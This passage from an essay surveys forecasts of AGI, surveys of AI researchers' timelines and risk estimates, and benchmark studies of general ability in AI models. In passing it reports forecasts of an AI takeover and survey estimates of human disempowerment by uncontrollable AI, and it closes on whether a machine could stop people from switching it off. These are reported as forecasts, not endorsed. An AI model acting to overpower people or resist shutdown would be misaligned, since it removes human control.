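The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his forecast the same week. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. He now expects AI to be as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. The speed of AI's progress in mathematics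 was an important reason for the change, along with METR's findings.

On 25 November Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, an estimate he called provisional, the website Digg reported. By minimal AGI, Legg means an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Discovering a new theory of physics or writing a great symphony would take what he calls full AGI, which covers everything human minds can do. His forecast is compatible with Hassabis's slightly later one because Hassabis sets a harder test, which only a few people could pass.

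Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as his median date for full automation, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He sees a roughly 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether better software can keep speeding up AI research without more computing power.

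Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree less than their dates suggest, and what happens by 2029 will be only modest evidence of which of them is the better forecaster. Kokotajlo gave an explosion by then at least 2.5 times the probability that Erdil did (50% against 20%), while Erdil gave no explosion by then at least 1.6 times the probability that Kokotajlo did (80% against 50%). On either estimate, governments should prepare for one, since few people would ignore a one-in-five chance of something so disruptive.

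Some of Erdil's other predictions will be easier to check. He expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the large online shop Steam, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed.

### What would count as success

Whether a forecast succeeds often depends on what its terms mean. Vinge predicted that by 2023 people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, not that it would exist by then. If researchers build it in 2028 with methods and chips much like those of 2023, he could claim to have been right, but if it takes another fundamental discovery, he was wrong. He also made a forecast that is easier to check: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

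Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 has a similar problem. A program has passed the five-minute Turing test, but in 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass a much stricter version, in which each judge questions each candidate for two hours. Judges who mistake a program for a human after five minutes may well identify it after two hours, so Kurzweil could be right by Turing's standard and still lose the bet.

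The same is true of AGI. If it arrived with the first general language models, as Agüera y Arcas thinks, Legg's date of 2028 was several years too late. If OpenAI had reached it by September 2026, as Brockman believes, Legg's date was about two years too late at most. By Simon's standard of any work that a person can do, all three are wrong, because no machine can yet do the work of a plumber. Current AI would partly match the machine in Darrach's article. It can read Shakespeare and tell a joke, and perhaps play office politics, but it would struggle to grease a car.

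The early forecasts by Simon and others were wrong by any of these definitions, since no machine met even the loosest one in 1985. Their failure shows that confident experts can be wrong by decades. Later forecasters aren't necessarily making the same mistake, because they can point to systems that already do much of what the early researchers only hoped for.

Nearly all of these dates are for machines that match or outperform people, rather than for machines that could overpower them. Mowshowitz lists separate forecasts for the date of a visible AI takeover and the last date at which people could prevent one. He reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thinks a takeover could happen within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz himself considers it unlikely, though realistically possible, that humanity will lose the ability to prevent a takeover in 2027. Past forecasts cannot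 show how reliable such estimates are, because people can compare many predictions of clever machines with real ones, but nobody has yet seen a machine try to overpower humanity.

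## Surveys of AI researchers

Most of the forecasters in the last section are famous and so not typical of their profession, but surveys also cover less prominent researchers. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of those questioned in the newest survey favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In a 2023 survey, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% chose faster progress. The two questions differ, so the wording may explain some of the change.

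The newest survey on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive polled the panel of computer scientists, economists and technologists described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May 2026. Panellists were asked whether more than half the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. AGI was defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. If it happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

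The date of 2050 is easy to misread, because it assumes that the panel will at some point agree. Allowing for the 20% chance that it won't, the odds by 2050 are only about 40%, and they reach 50% in the late 2050s. (This is rough, since the medians come from separate questions.)

On this evidence, Hassabis's forecast of AGI in two to three years isn't typical of the field. His definition can't explain the difference, since his test is harder than the panel's. The timing might explain a little, because the panel answered before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Company leaders' forecasts have differed from the field's for a while. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in January 2025 these leaders gave AGI a 25% chance by 2026, though without a clear definition.

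Cian O'Donovan and colleagues, who surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, think the most outspoken people mislead the public. They told Tech Brew (2025) that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that the researchers closest to the technology are less certain about it. Only 4% of the people they invited took part in the survey.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional society, asked about methods instead of dates. Its report, AAAI (2025), includes a survey of 475 people, 67% of them academics and 53% in North America, according to The Decoder. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* highlights that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. This is evidence against the claim that the field thinks bigger computers are enough to produce AGI. But those respondents didn't necessarily think AGI was impossible or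 even distant, since they could expect someone to find a new approach soon.

### Earlier surveys

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the best-known early survey in 2012 and 2013. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* asked when there would be a 50% chance of a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The 170 people who replied, 31% of those invited, gave a median answer of 2040. But the sample leaned towards people who believed such a machine was coming. The computer scientist Toby Walsh points out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that 72 of the 170 came from a conference on AGI, and only 29 were among the 100 most cited authors in AI. Those 29 gave a median of 2050.

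Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who had found the error in Armstrong and Sotala's spreadsheet, tried to avoid this problem by writing to everyone who had recently published at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first round. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third, which covered six publication venues instead of two. The dates below are when the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance.

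| Year of survey | Respondents | Response rate | Machines better at every task | Every occupation automatable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

A separate 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), set a lower bar, requiring machines to beat the median worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. The combined forecast was 2060, almost the same as the 2016 and 2022 forecasts for all tasks. Either the last 10% of tasks are trivial, which seems implausible, or respondents paid little attention to the definition. Commentators can be careless with definitions too. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attaches Müller and Bostrom's definition to Grace's dates.

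### Every task, but not every occupation

The strangest result in any of these surveys is in the last column of the table. One group of respondents read that "high-level machine intelligence" exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another group, chosen at random, read about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups were told to ignore jobs where being human matters in itself, such as jury service, and to consider only what was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

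An occupation is made up of tasks. A surgeon examines patients, cuts, stitches, and talks to families, and if machines do all of these better and more cheaply, they can do the surgeon's job. Fitting the tasks together is also a task. So full automation should come no later than machines that are better at every task. Yet AI researchers surveyed in 2023 forecast that it would come 69 years later, and the gap was even larger in the two earlier rounds.

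Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues write in the 2025 version of their paper that they don't know why the answers about tasks and occupations differed. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Before the question about occupations, people were asked about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then asked to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. (The most common category was computing and mathematics.) People may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".

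Thinking about particular jobs seems the most plausible explanation. Many people asked how long it will take to pack up their house will say a weekend, but they would probably give a longer answer if they were first asked to go through the kitchen, the loft and the shed. Similarly, it is easy to imagine "every task" as one big thing that a clever enough machine would do until a list of occupations reminds you how much it includes.

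This suggests that researchers don't share a settled picture of a machine that outdoes people at everything. That doesn't make the idea incoherent, since people can misjudge how long something will take even when they have a clear idea of the result. But anyone who quotes 2047 as the profession's view should also quote 2116, and few do. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, checked 20 papers that cited the survey. Seven gave a date or probability from these two questions. Six reported only the forecast for tasks, and one reported both.

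Both dates come from averaging the responses, and neither is what a typical respondent said. Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average crosses 50% in 2047. Adamczewski combined both questions and used medians instead, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. This summary is sensible, though it averages two answers that should have been the same.

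### Other effects of wording

Half the respondents in each round gave the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being reached. The other half gave the chance that it would be reached within 10 years, 20 years, and either 40 or 50 years. In 2023, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance that machines would be better than people at every task within 17 years, while the second group's implied 34 years. Grace and colleagues don't know which method is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

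The survey questions most relevant to a machine that could overpower humanity are those about catastrophe. One group gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Another group gave a median of 10% for the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. The figures are good evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously, but poor evidence of how large it is. In a related study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked.

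Researchers disagree widely even when they answer identically worded questions. When Adamczewski combined the two questions, the middle half of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. On occupations, the probabilities given for 2100 clustered near zero and near certainty. Researchers don't seem to know how divided they are. When asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

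### How many say "never"

Many AI researchers do not think superhuman AI is inevitable. The number who say so in a survey depends partly on how easy it is to give that answer.

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, asked 193 fellows of the same professional society when superintelligence, as Bostrom defines it, would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, a quarter chose "never", one of four possible answers, and two-thirds chose "more than 25 years". Müller and Bostrom also let respondents answer "never" for each probability they asked about. Only 4% did so for a 50% chance of human-level machines, but 16% did for a 90% chance.

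Grace's respondents had to type "never" themselves if that was their answer, and the researchers recorded it as 100 million years. Adamczewski gives the average wait for a 50% chance of automating every occupation as 784,000 years, so at most 0.8% of respondents can have written "never". When the question was about every task, the average was 1,310 years, so nobody wrote "never". Etzioni's question was also about something more demanding, which must account for some of the difference between the two surveys' results.

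Of the researchers asked for the chance that every occupation would be automatable within 50 years, half said 10% or less, and at least 15% said zero. The median estimate of the chance that every task would be automatable within 40 years was 50%.

Respondents were also doubtful about the step from human-level machines to something far beyond. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be "vastly better" than humans at all professions, something like Chalmers's AI++, within two years of machines surpassing humans at every task, and a 60% chance within thirty years. The median respondent also gave about an even chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct.

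These answers apply to the weaker kind of inevitability, since the question about tasks included the assumption that research would continue. The 2026 panel's question had no such condition, so its 20% chance of no agreed AGI by 2100 can include wars, bans and unresolved disagreement about what "AGI" means. None of these surveys included a question about whether people could stop the research.

### Who answers

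In 2023, 85% of the researchers invited to take the survey didn't take part. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that people who weren't worried about AI had ignored the invitation. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Respondents who had given little thought to superhuman machines also gave a median 5% chance of extinction or disempowerment, the same as everyone else.

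That is a good defence of the figures on risk, but the dates have some known distortions. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average invitee, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely, and they expected machines to be better at every task 11 years sooner than others did, so the date might have been slightly earlier if everyone had responded. These biases are small compared with a 69-year gap caused by a change of wording.

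### Moving dates and early results

The forecast date for AI that can do every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in the fourteen months to October 2023, during which ChatGPT came out. Yet forecasts for 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Researchers seem to have changed their general impression of AI much more than their view of what it would do next.

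A survey can establish what a profession believes, but the profession can be wrong. Most American geologists in the 1930s rejected continental drift, and even an accurate poll would have reported their mistaken view. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI but have no known skill at forecasting.

Some of the forecasts can already be checked, and they underestimated how fast AI would improve. In 2025 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that a model reached 33% on one version of the test soon after the survey closed.

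The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected machines to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 22, and solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in 27. The last of these took three years, while robots still cannot wire a new house, which the researchers had expected to come first.

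## What tests of AI systems show about general ability

If ability were a single quantity, a machine that could solve a major mathematical problem would already be able to do easier tasks, such as wiring a house. Wiring a house also requires physical skill, but similar gaps appear in purely mental work. Researchers have tested thousands of AI models on dozens of benchmarks, so we can check how closely ability in real systems resembles a single quantity.

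### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues proposed levels of AGI that run from Emerging to Superhuman, with separate columns for narrow and general systems. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces part of the grid. In the narrow column, spelling checkers and picture generators were rated Expert, Deep Blue was rated Virtuoso, and AlphaFold and the chess program Stockfish were rated Superhuman. The top three levels of the general column were empty.

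An AI has to meet a level's standard on most cognitive tasks to reach that level as a general system, though it may do much better on some. Its level therefore depends on which tasks are included.

According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that the grid treats generality as a yes-or-no property, and they propose five degrees instead. This seems a clear improvement. The grid classes both AlphaZero and Stockfish as "narrow", although AlphaZero plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, while Stockfish plays only chess.

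### Ten abilities and a score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI on the abilities that psychologists measure in people, comparing it with a well-educated adult. It divides human thinking into ten broad abilities, following the standard hierarchy that has the g factor at the top, and gives each ability 10 points. An AI that scored all 100 points would be an AGI.

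| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
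| Long-term memory storage | Name somebody you met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a text quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The total doubled in about two years, but both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Developers work around this by letting a model reread a huge amount of text each time, such as all the code in a project. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that rereading takes a lot of computation and is inadequate for work that builds on weeks of experience.

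The score stops at the level of a proficient adult, so it can show how many human abilities a system lacks but not how far it surpasses people in the others. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, so a later model that settles a famous conjecture can't score higher in that area. A machine could outperform everyone in nine of the ten areas and still score only 90.

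Full marks are also a high standard for a person, because they require mastery of everything tested, including rhythm and mental rotation. A well-educated adult who is deaf could score no more than 90. Aguilera Briones notes that the definition leaves open whether an AI may have help from carefully written prompts.

Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind have since taken a similar approach. They describe the levels of AGI as a first step and propose their own list of human mental abilities for an AGI to match.

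### Averages that hide a zero

Adding up points lets strength in one area offset weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 points but no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

Fares Fourati, of the King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, proposes changing the average instead in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. The ordinary, arithmetic mean adds ten scores and divides by ten. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the tenth root, which punishes low scores much more. With each ability marked out of 100, GPT-5's geometric mean is

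(90 × 100 × 100 × 70 × 40 × 0 × 40 × 40 × 60 × 30)^(1/10) = 0

The harmonic mean, which is calculated from the reciprocals of the scores, is even stricter. The table also shows how GPT-5 would score if it gained a modest ability to store memories and nothing else changed.

| Way of combining the ten scores | GPT-5 as tested | With memory storage raised from 0 to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57 | 60 |
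| Geometric mean | 0 | 54 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 49 |
| Lowest single score | 0 | 30 |

So the same improvement adds 3 points or 54, depending on which type of average is used. Fourati replaces the zero score with a millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of about 16 instead of zero. That result depends mostly on the replacement value, since using one mark out of 100 gives 39.

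Fourati's preferred measure averages over a range of means, from harmonic to arithmetic, and gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. Versions of GPT-5 scored 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and he points out that 24% is closer to those scores than the model's arithmetic mean is. But percentages from two unrelated tests can be close by chance, so this is weak support for his measure.

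A strict average also depends on how finely the testers divide the abilities. GPT-5 scored 6 out of 10 for hearing because it recognised speech perfectly and had a fairly good voice, but it scored nothing for rhythm or musical judgment. Taking the geometric mean within hearing as well would reduce that 6 almost to zero. The same reasoning would lead to the absurd conclusion that the deaf adult has no general intelligence.

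Fourati is right about work that needs every ability at once. A doctor who forgot each patient overnight would be dangerous however much medicine she knew. In other work, strengths can make up for weaknesses, and some weaknesses don't matter, as a poor sense of rhythm doesn't when proving a theorem. The right way to average abilities depends on the job, so it can't be a fixed property of the machine.

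### Do scores rise together?

If ability were one quantity, models would finish in nearly the same order on every test. Epoch AI compared model rankings on about 15 benchmarks, using a correlation that is 1 when two tests rank the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in coding almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

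Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones, because a model from 2025 will score higher than one from 2019 on almost any test.

Factor analysis is a way to find the smallest number of underlying quantities that would account for all the scores. Several groups have applied it to AI models, and their results look inconsistent. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2023 study that found three factors across 29 models, and a 2024 study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac that found a general factor. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor accounts for almost 70% of the variation, though up to three were detectable. The table also includes *AGC-Bench* (2026), a study of creativity, and *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), a study of safety tests.

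| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation due to the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| The same, after removing the trend over time | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 77% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 areas of creativity | 81.5% |
| *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* | 134 | 8 safety benchmarks | 47% |

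For comparison, the largest factor in tests of people usually accounts for 40% to 60%.

These percentages are hard to compare because they depend on the number of tests. Suppose there are k tests and every pair has the same correlation, r. The largest factor (strictly, the first principal component) then accounts for this share of the variation:

(1 + (k − 1) × r)/k

If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the first principal component explains 63% of the variance in scores for four tests but only 52% for thirty. Krakauer reported a fall to 64% for four benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports about half for a much larger collection. Both figures are roughly what a correlation of 0.5 would produce.

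The fall to 64% is also uncertain because that figure comes from only four models, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* calls its conclusions provisional for this reason. A more useful result in the paper allows for general progress over time. Krakauer subtracted the improvement expected from each model's release date, and the largest factor still accounted for 77%. Models that are unusually good for their age at one thing tend to be unusually good at the others too.

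The largest study reached a similar conclusion with more careful methods. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures for the scores of more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. They preferred a structure with a strong general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. Bigger models reliably scored higher on the general factor. Training models to follow instructions raised their scores for that skill but was associated with lower scores on a test of looser reasoning about stories. Hardy and colleagues suggest that improving the first skill may weaken the second.

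### One cause or many

A general factor shows that abilities are correlated but doesn't explain why. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

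In a deep world, a machine that outthinks people at everything would be good even at tasks nobody had prepared it for. In a contingent world, somebody would have to pay for every improvement, although a rich enough company might keep paying for a long time.

Models that scored high on the second-largest factor in Epoch AI's data were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks, but bad at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI named the factor "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, and exceptional mathematics didn't come with it, which slightly favours the contingent world. Anthropic's models have since caught up in mathematics, but it isn't clear whether this came from a general improvement or special effort.

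The best test of general ability would be a benchmark for some unusual skill that no developer had trained for. Epoch AI says that outsiders can't easily design one, because they don't know what the models saw in training.

The study of creativity comes closest to such a test, since few companies advertise how well their models write short stories. The researchers still found a general factor after removing the part of each score that a test of abstract reasoning could predict. By contrast, it took three factors to describe scores on safety tests, and the factor for how strictly a model refuses requests had almost no correlation (0.01) with the one that included truthfulness. Refusing depends on how developers want a model to behave as well as on what it can do, so there is less reason to expect a single factor.

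All these studies are also limited because they compare language models only with other language models. If we added the chess program Stockfish, it would come first at chess and last at everything else, and the correlations with chess would drop. Adding people would be an even bigger problem, because most people find simple visual puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions very hard, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single scale can rank people and models correctly on both.

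*ADELE technical blog*, which describes another method of testing AI, attributes the disagreement between studies to changing sets of models and to benchmarks that cover too little of what minds can do. More varied tests would surely help, as the page suggests, but the number of factors found will always depend partly on which models are tested.

Even where one number describes the rankings well, it has no natural unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is not 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets 4. Epoch AI now combines 59 benchmarks into one index covering 264 models. The index is useful for judging which of two models is more capable, but "twice as capable" has no clear meaning on it.

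### Superhuman mathematics and paid work

The most impressive evidence of strength comes from mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, more than in 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a year was four. How often a problem is mentioned is a reasonable measure of how many people had cared about it and failed to solve it, though it isn't the same as importance.

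djbinder found no sign that AI results are mostly counterexamples, which a fast machine can find by trying a huge number of cases. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, studied the 372 results that OpenAI released on a single day in October. The results covered most broad areas of mathematics, and only 21% were counterexamples. They were also cheap to produce. Each took an average of about three hours of the computing that ChatGPT's professional subscribers use, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

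OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and it made progress on only about 9% of them, though that is far more than any mathematician could manage. In mathematics, as in chess, a "superhuman" system is better than people but need not be able to solve everything. Some of the AI results, such as the minimum for matrix multiplication, prove limits on what any machine can do.

Skill at mathematics isn't enough to show that a system is general, because a machine could in principle be good only at proving theorems, as Stockfish is good only at chess. Paid work is better evidence of breadth. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. At the time, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November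 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The human standard in this test is higher than it may seem, because a different specialist did each kind of project. One freelancer would probably fail most of the projects outside her own trade. A single model that matches the specialists on two projects in five therefore has a wider range of skills than most people. But it does worse than the specialists on the other three, and the test covers only work that people can deliver through a computer.

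### Mugs, steam and neon signs

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that are easy to explain and easy for people to answer, so it is surprising when a leading model fails one. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

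The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in families of four close variants, and when Kelly and colleagues required a model to be consistently right across a family, the average for those five fell to 86%. The weakest model nearly always got at least one answer in a family right, but it was consistently right less than a fifth of the time.

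For the best models, simple multiplication explains most of the drop. If a model gets each answer right 97% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated, it will get four in a row right with a probability of

0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.885

This is close to the 86% that Kelly and colleagues measured, which suggests that the best models occasionally slip on questions they can do, rather than failing completely at certain kinds of question. Consistent with this, the five best models got at least one answer right in every family. The questions are also harder for AI than ordinary easy ones, because the researchers built them from questions that some model had already got wrong.

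Occasional mistakes still matter in long tasks. If a machine does each step of a twenty-step job correctly 97% of the time, it will complete the whole job without error only about 54% of the time, unless it notices and corrects its mistakes. This may be one reason why a system that can prove theorems still fails at most freelance projects. It can use a program to check a proof, but no program can check whether a client will like a design.

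Almost three-quarters of the wrong answers involved seeing, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) had found the same weakness in slightly older models. In one of its tests, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid looking again in boxes that can't contain one. People working from memory averaged 0.90 out of 1. The models could look back at every earlier move, yet several scored almost zero on the harder picture version. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easier picture version, and its results varied widely over three identical runs.

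When Haznitrama and colleagues added a written description of the boxes, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99, although the description contained nothing that wasn't in the picture. The models did poorly at using the information in front of them, whereas people had trouble remembering it. Yet the same study found a strong general factor across ten standard benchmarks for 156 models. Scores on different benchmarks can rise together despite such gaps, because a gap that nearly all the models share hardly affects the correlations between scores. This is the "strange intelligence" that Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe, and a strong general factor is no evidence against it.

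### The claim that AGI has already arrived

Four professors at the University of California, San Diego argued in the journal Nature that AGI was already here, some months before OpenAI's president welcomed the AGI era. They were the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy. Erika Johnson explains their case in an article for the university.

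Chen and colleagues take general intelligence to mean competence across a broad range of subjects, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. They don't require it to be perfect, since no person is, or to cover every task, work the way a human mind does, or exceed human ability. "Insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too," Chen told Johnson.

They then judge AI as we judge people, by increasingly demanding evidence:

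- holding an adequate conversation, as in the Turing test
- expert work, such as winning olympiad gold medals and solving PhD-level problems in several fields
- revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make

They thought leading models had met the first two standards, and that it would be unfair to require the third, which almost no one meets. Results in mathematics from late 2026 make even the third look attainable, at least in that field.

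They answer the common objection that models make things up by pointing out that people have false memories and biases too. Another common objection is that models have no bodies, and they reply that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and a synthetic voice, yet nobody doubted his intelligence. They also think companies confuse the issue by demanding reliability and profit, which may result from intelligence but are not part of it.

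Goldfeder and colleagues reply to Chen and his co-authors with a test from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to make a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. They take this to show that language alone isn't enough for intelligence, because people adapt well to places they have never seen. But failing the test doesn't necessarily show a lack of intelligence, since Stephen Hawking couldn't have made the coffee either, though he could have told someone else how to find the cups. The fair test for a language model is whether it could direct a helper around the kitchen from pictures. The results on vision suggest it would usually succeed but sometimes make an odd mistake.

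Memory is a bigger problem for Chen's argument. By the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 had only 57% of what an AGI needs, and it couldn't store what it learned. Chen could answer with the case of Henry Molaison, an American who had part of his brain removed in 1953 to treat his epilepsy. He could hardly form new memories of facts or events for the rest of his life, but his IQ stayed above average. If Molaison still had general intelligence, lacking that kind of memory doesn't rule it out.

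But excusing each weakness separately is a mistake. Hawking couldn't move, Molaison couldn't remember and a blind person can't see, and each had or has many other abilities to rely on. A system with all three weaknesses may not be as generally intelligent as any of them. Molaison also needed other people to look after him. One side in this dispute cares about intelligent conversation and the other about the ability to hold down a job, and a person can have the first without the second.

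### Which standards current systems meet

Much of the argument about whether AGI has arrived disappears once we ask about one standard at a time.

| Standard | Most relevant result | Met by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: broad, flexible competence like an individual person's | Conversation, olympiad medals and PhD-level problems | Yes, by their account |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: all the mental abilities of a well-educated adult | 57% for GPT-5 in 2025, and errors in seeing since | Probably not |
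| OpenAI's charter: better than people at most economically valuable work | 41.3% of freelance projects | No |
| Bostrom: vastly better than the best people in practically every field | Superhuman results in mathematics | No |

Better test results could change the table's last column, but they can't settle which row defines "AGI" correctly. If a model scored 100% on the Remote Labor Index, Chen would say it had already been an AGI for some time, while someone who thinks an AGI must be able to do plumbing would say it still wasn't one.

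Tests are much more useful for correcting claims about particular abilities than claims about general ability. They show that AI can do original mathematics, and that even the best models have trouble with some things a child can do.

None of these tests measures power, so even perfect scores on all of them would not show whether a machine could stop people from switching it off.
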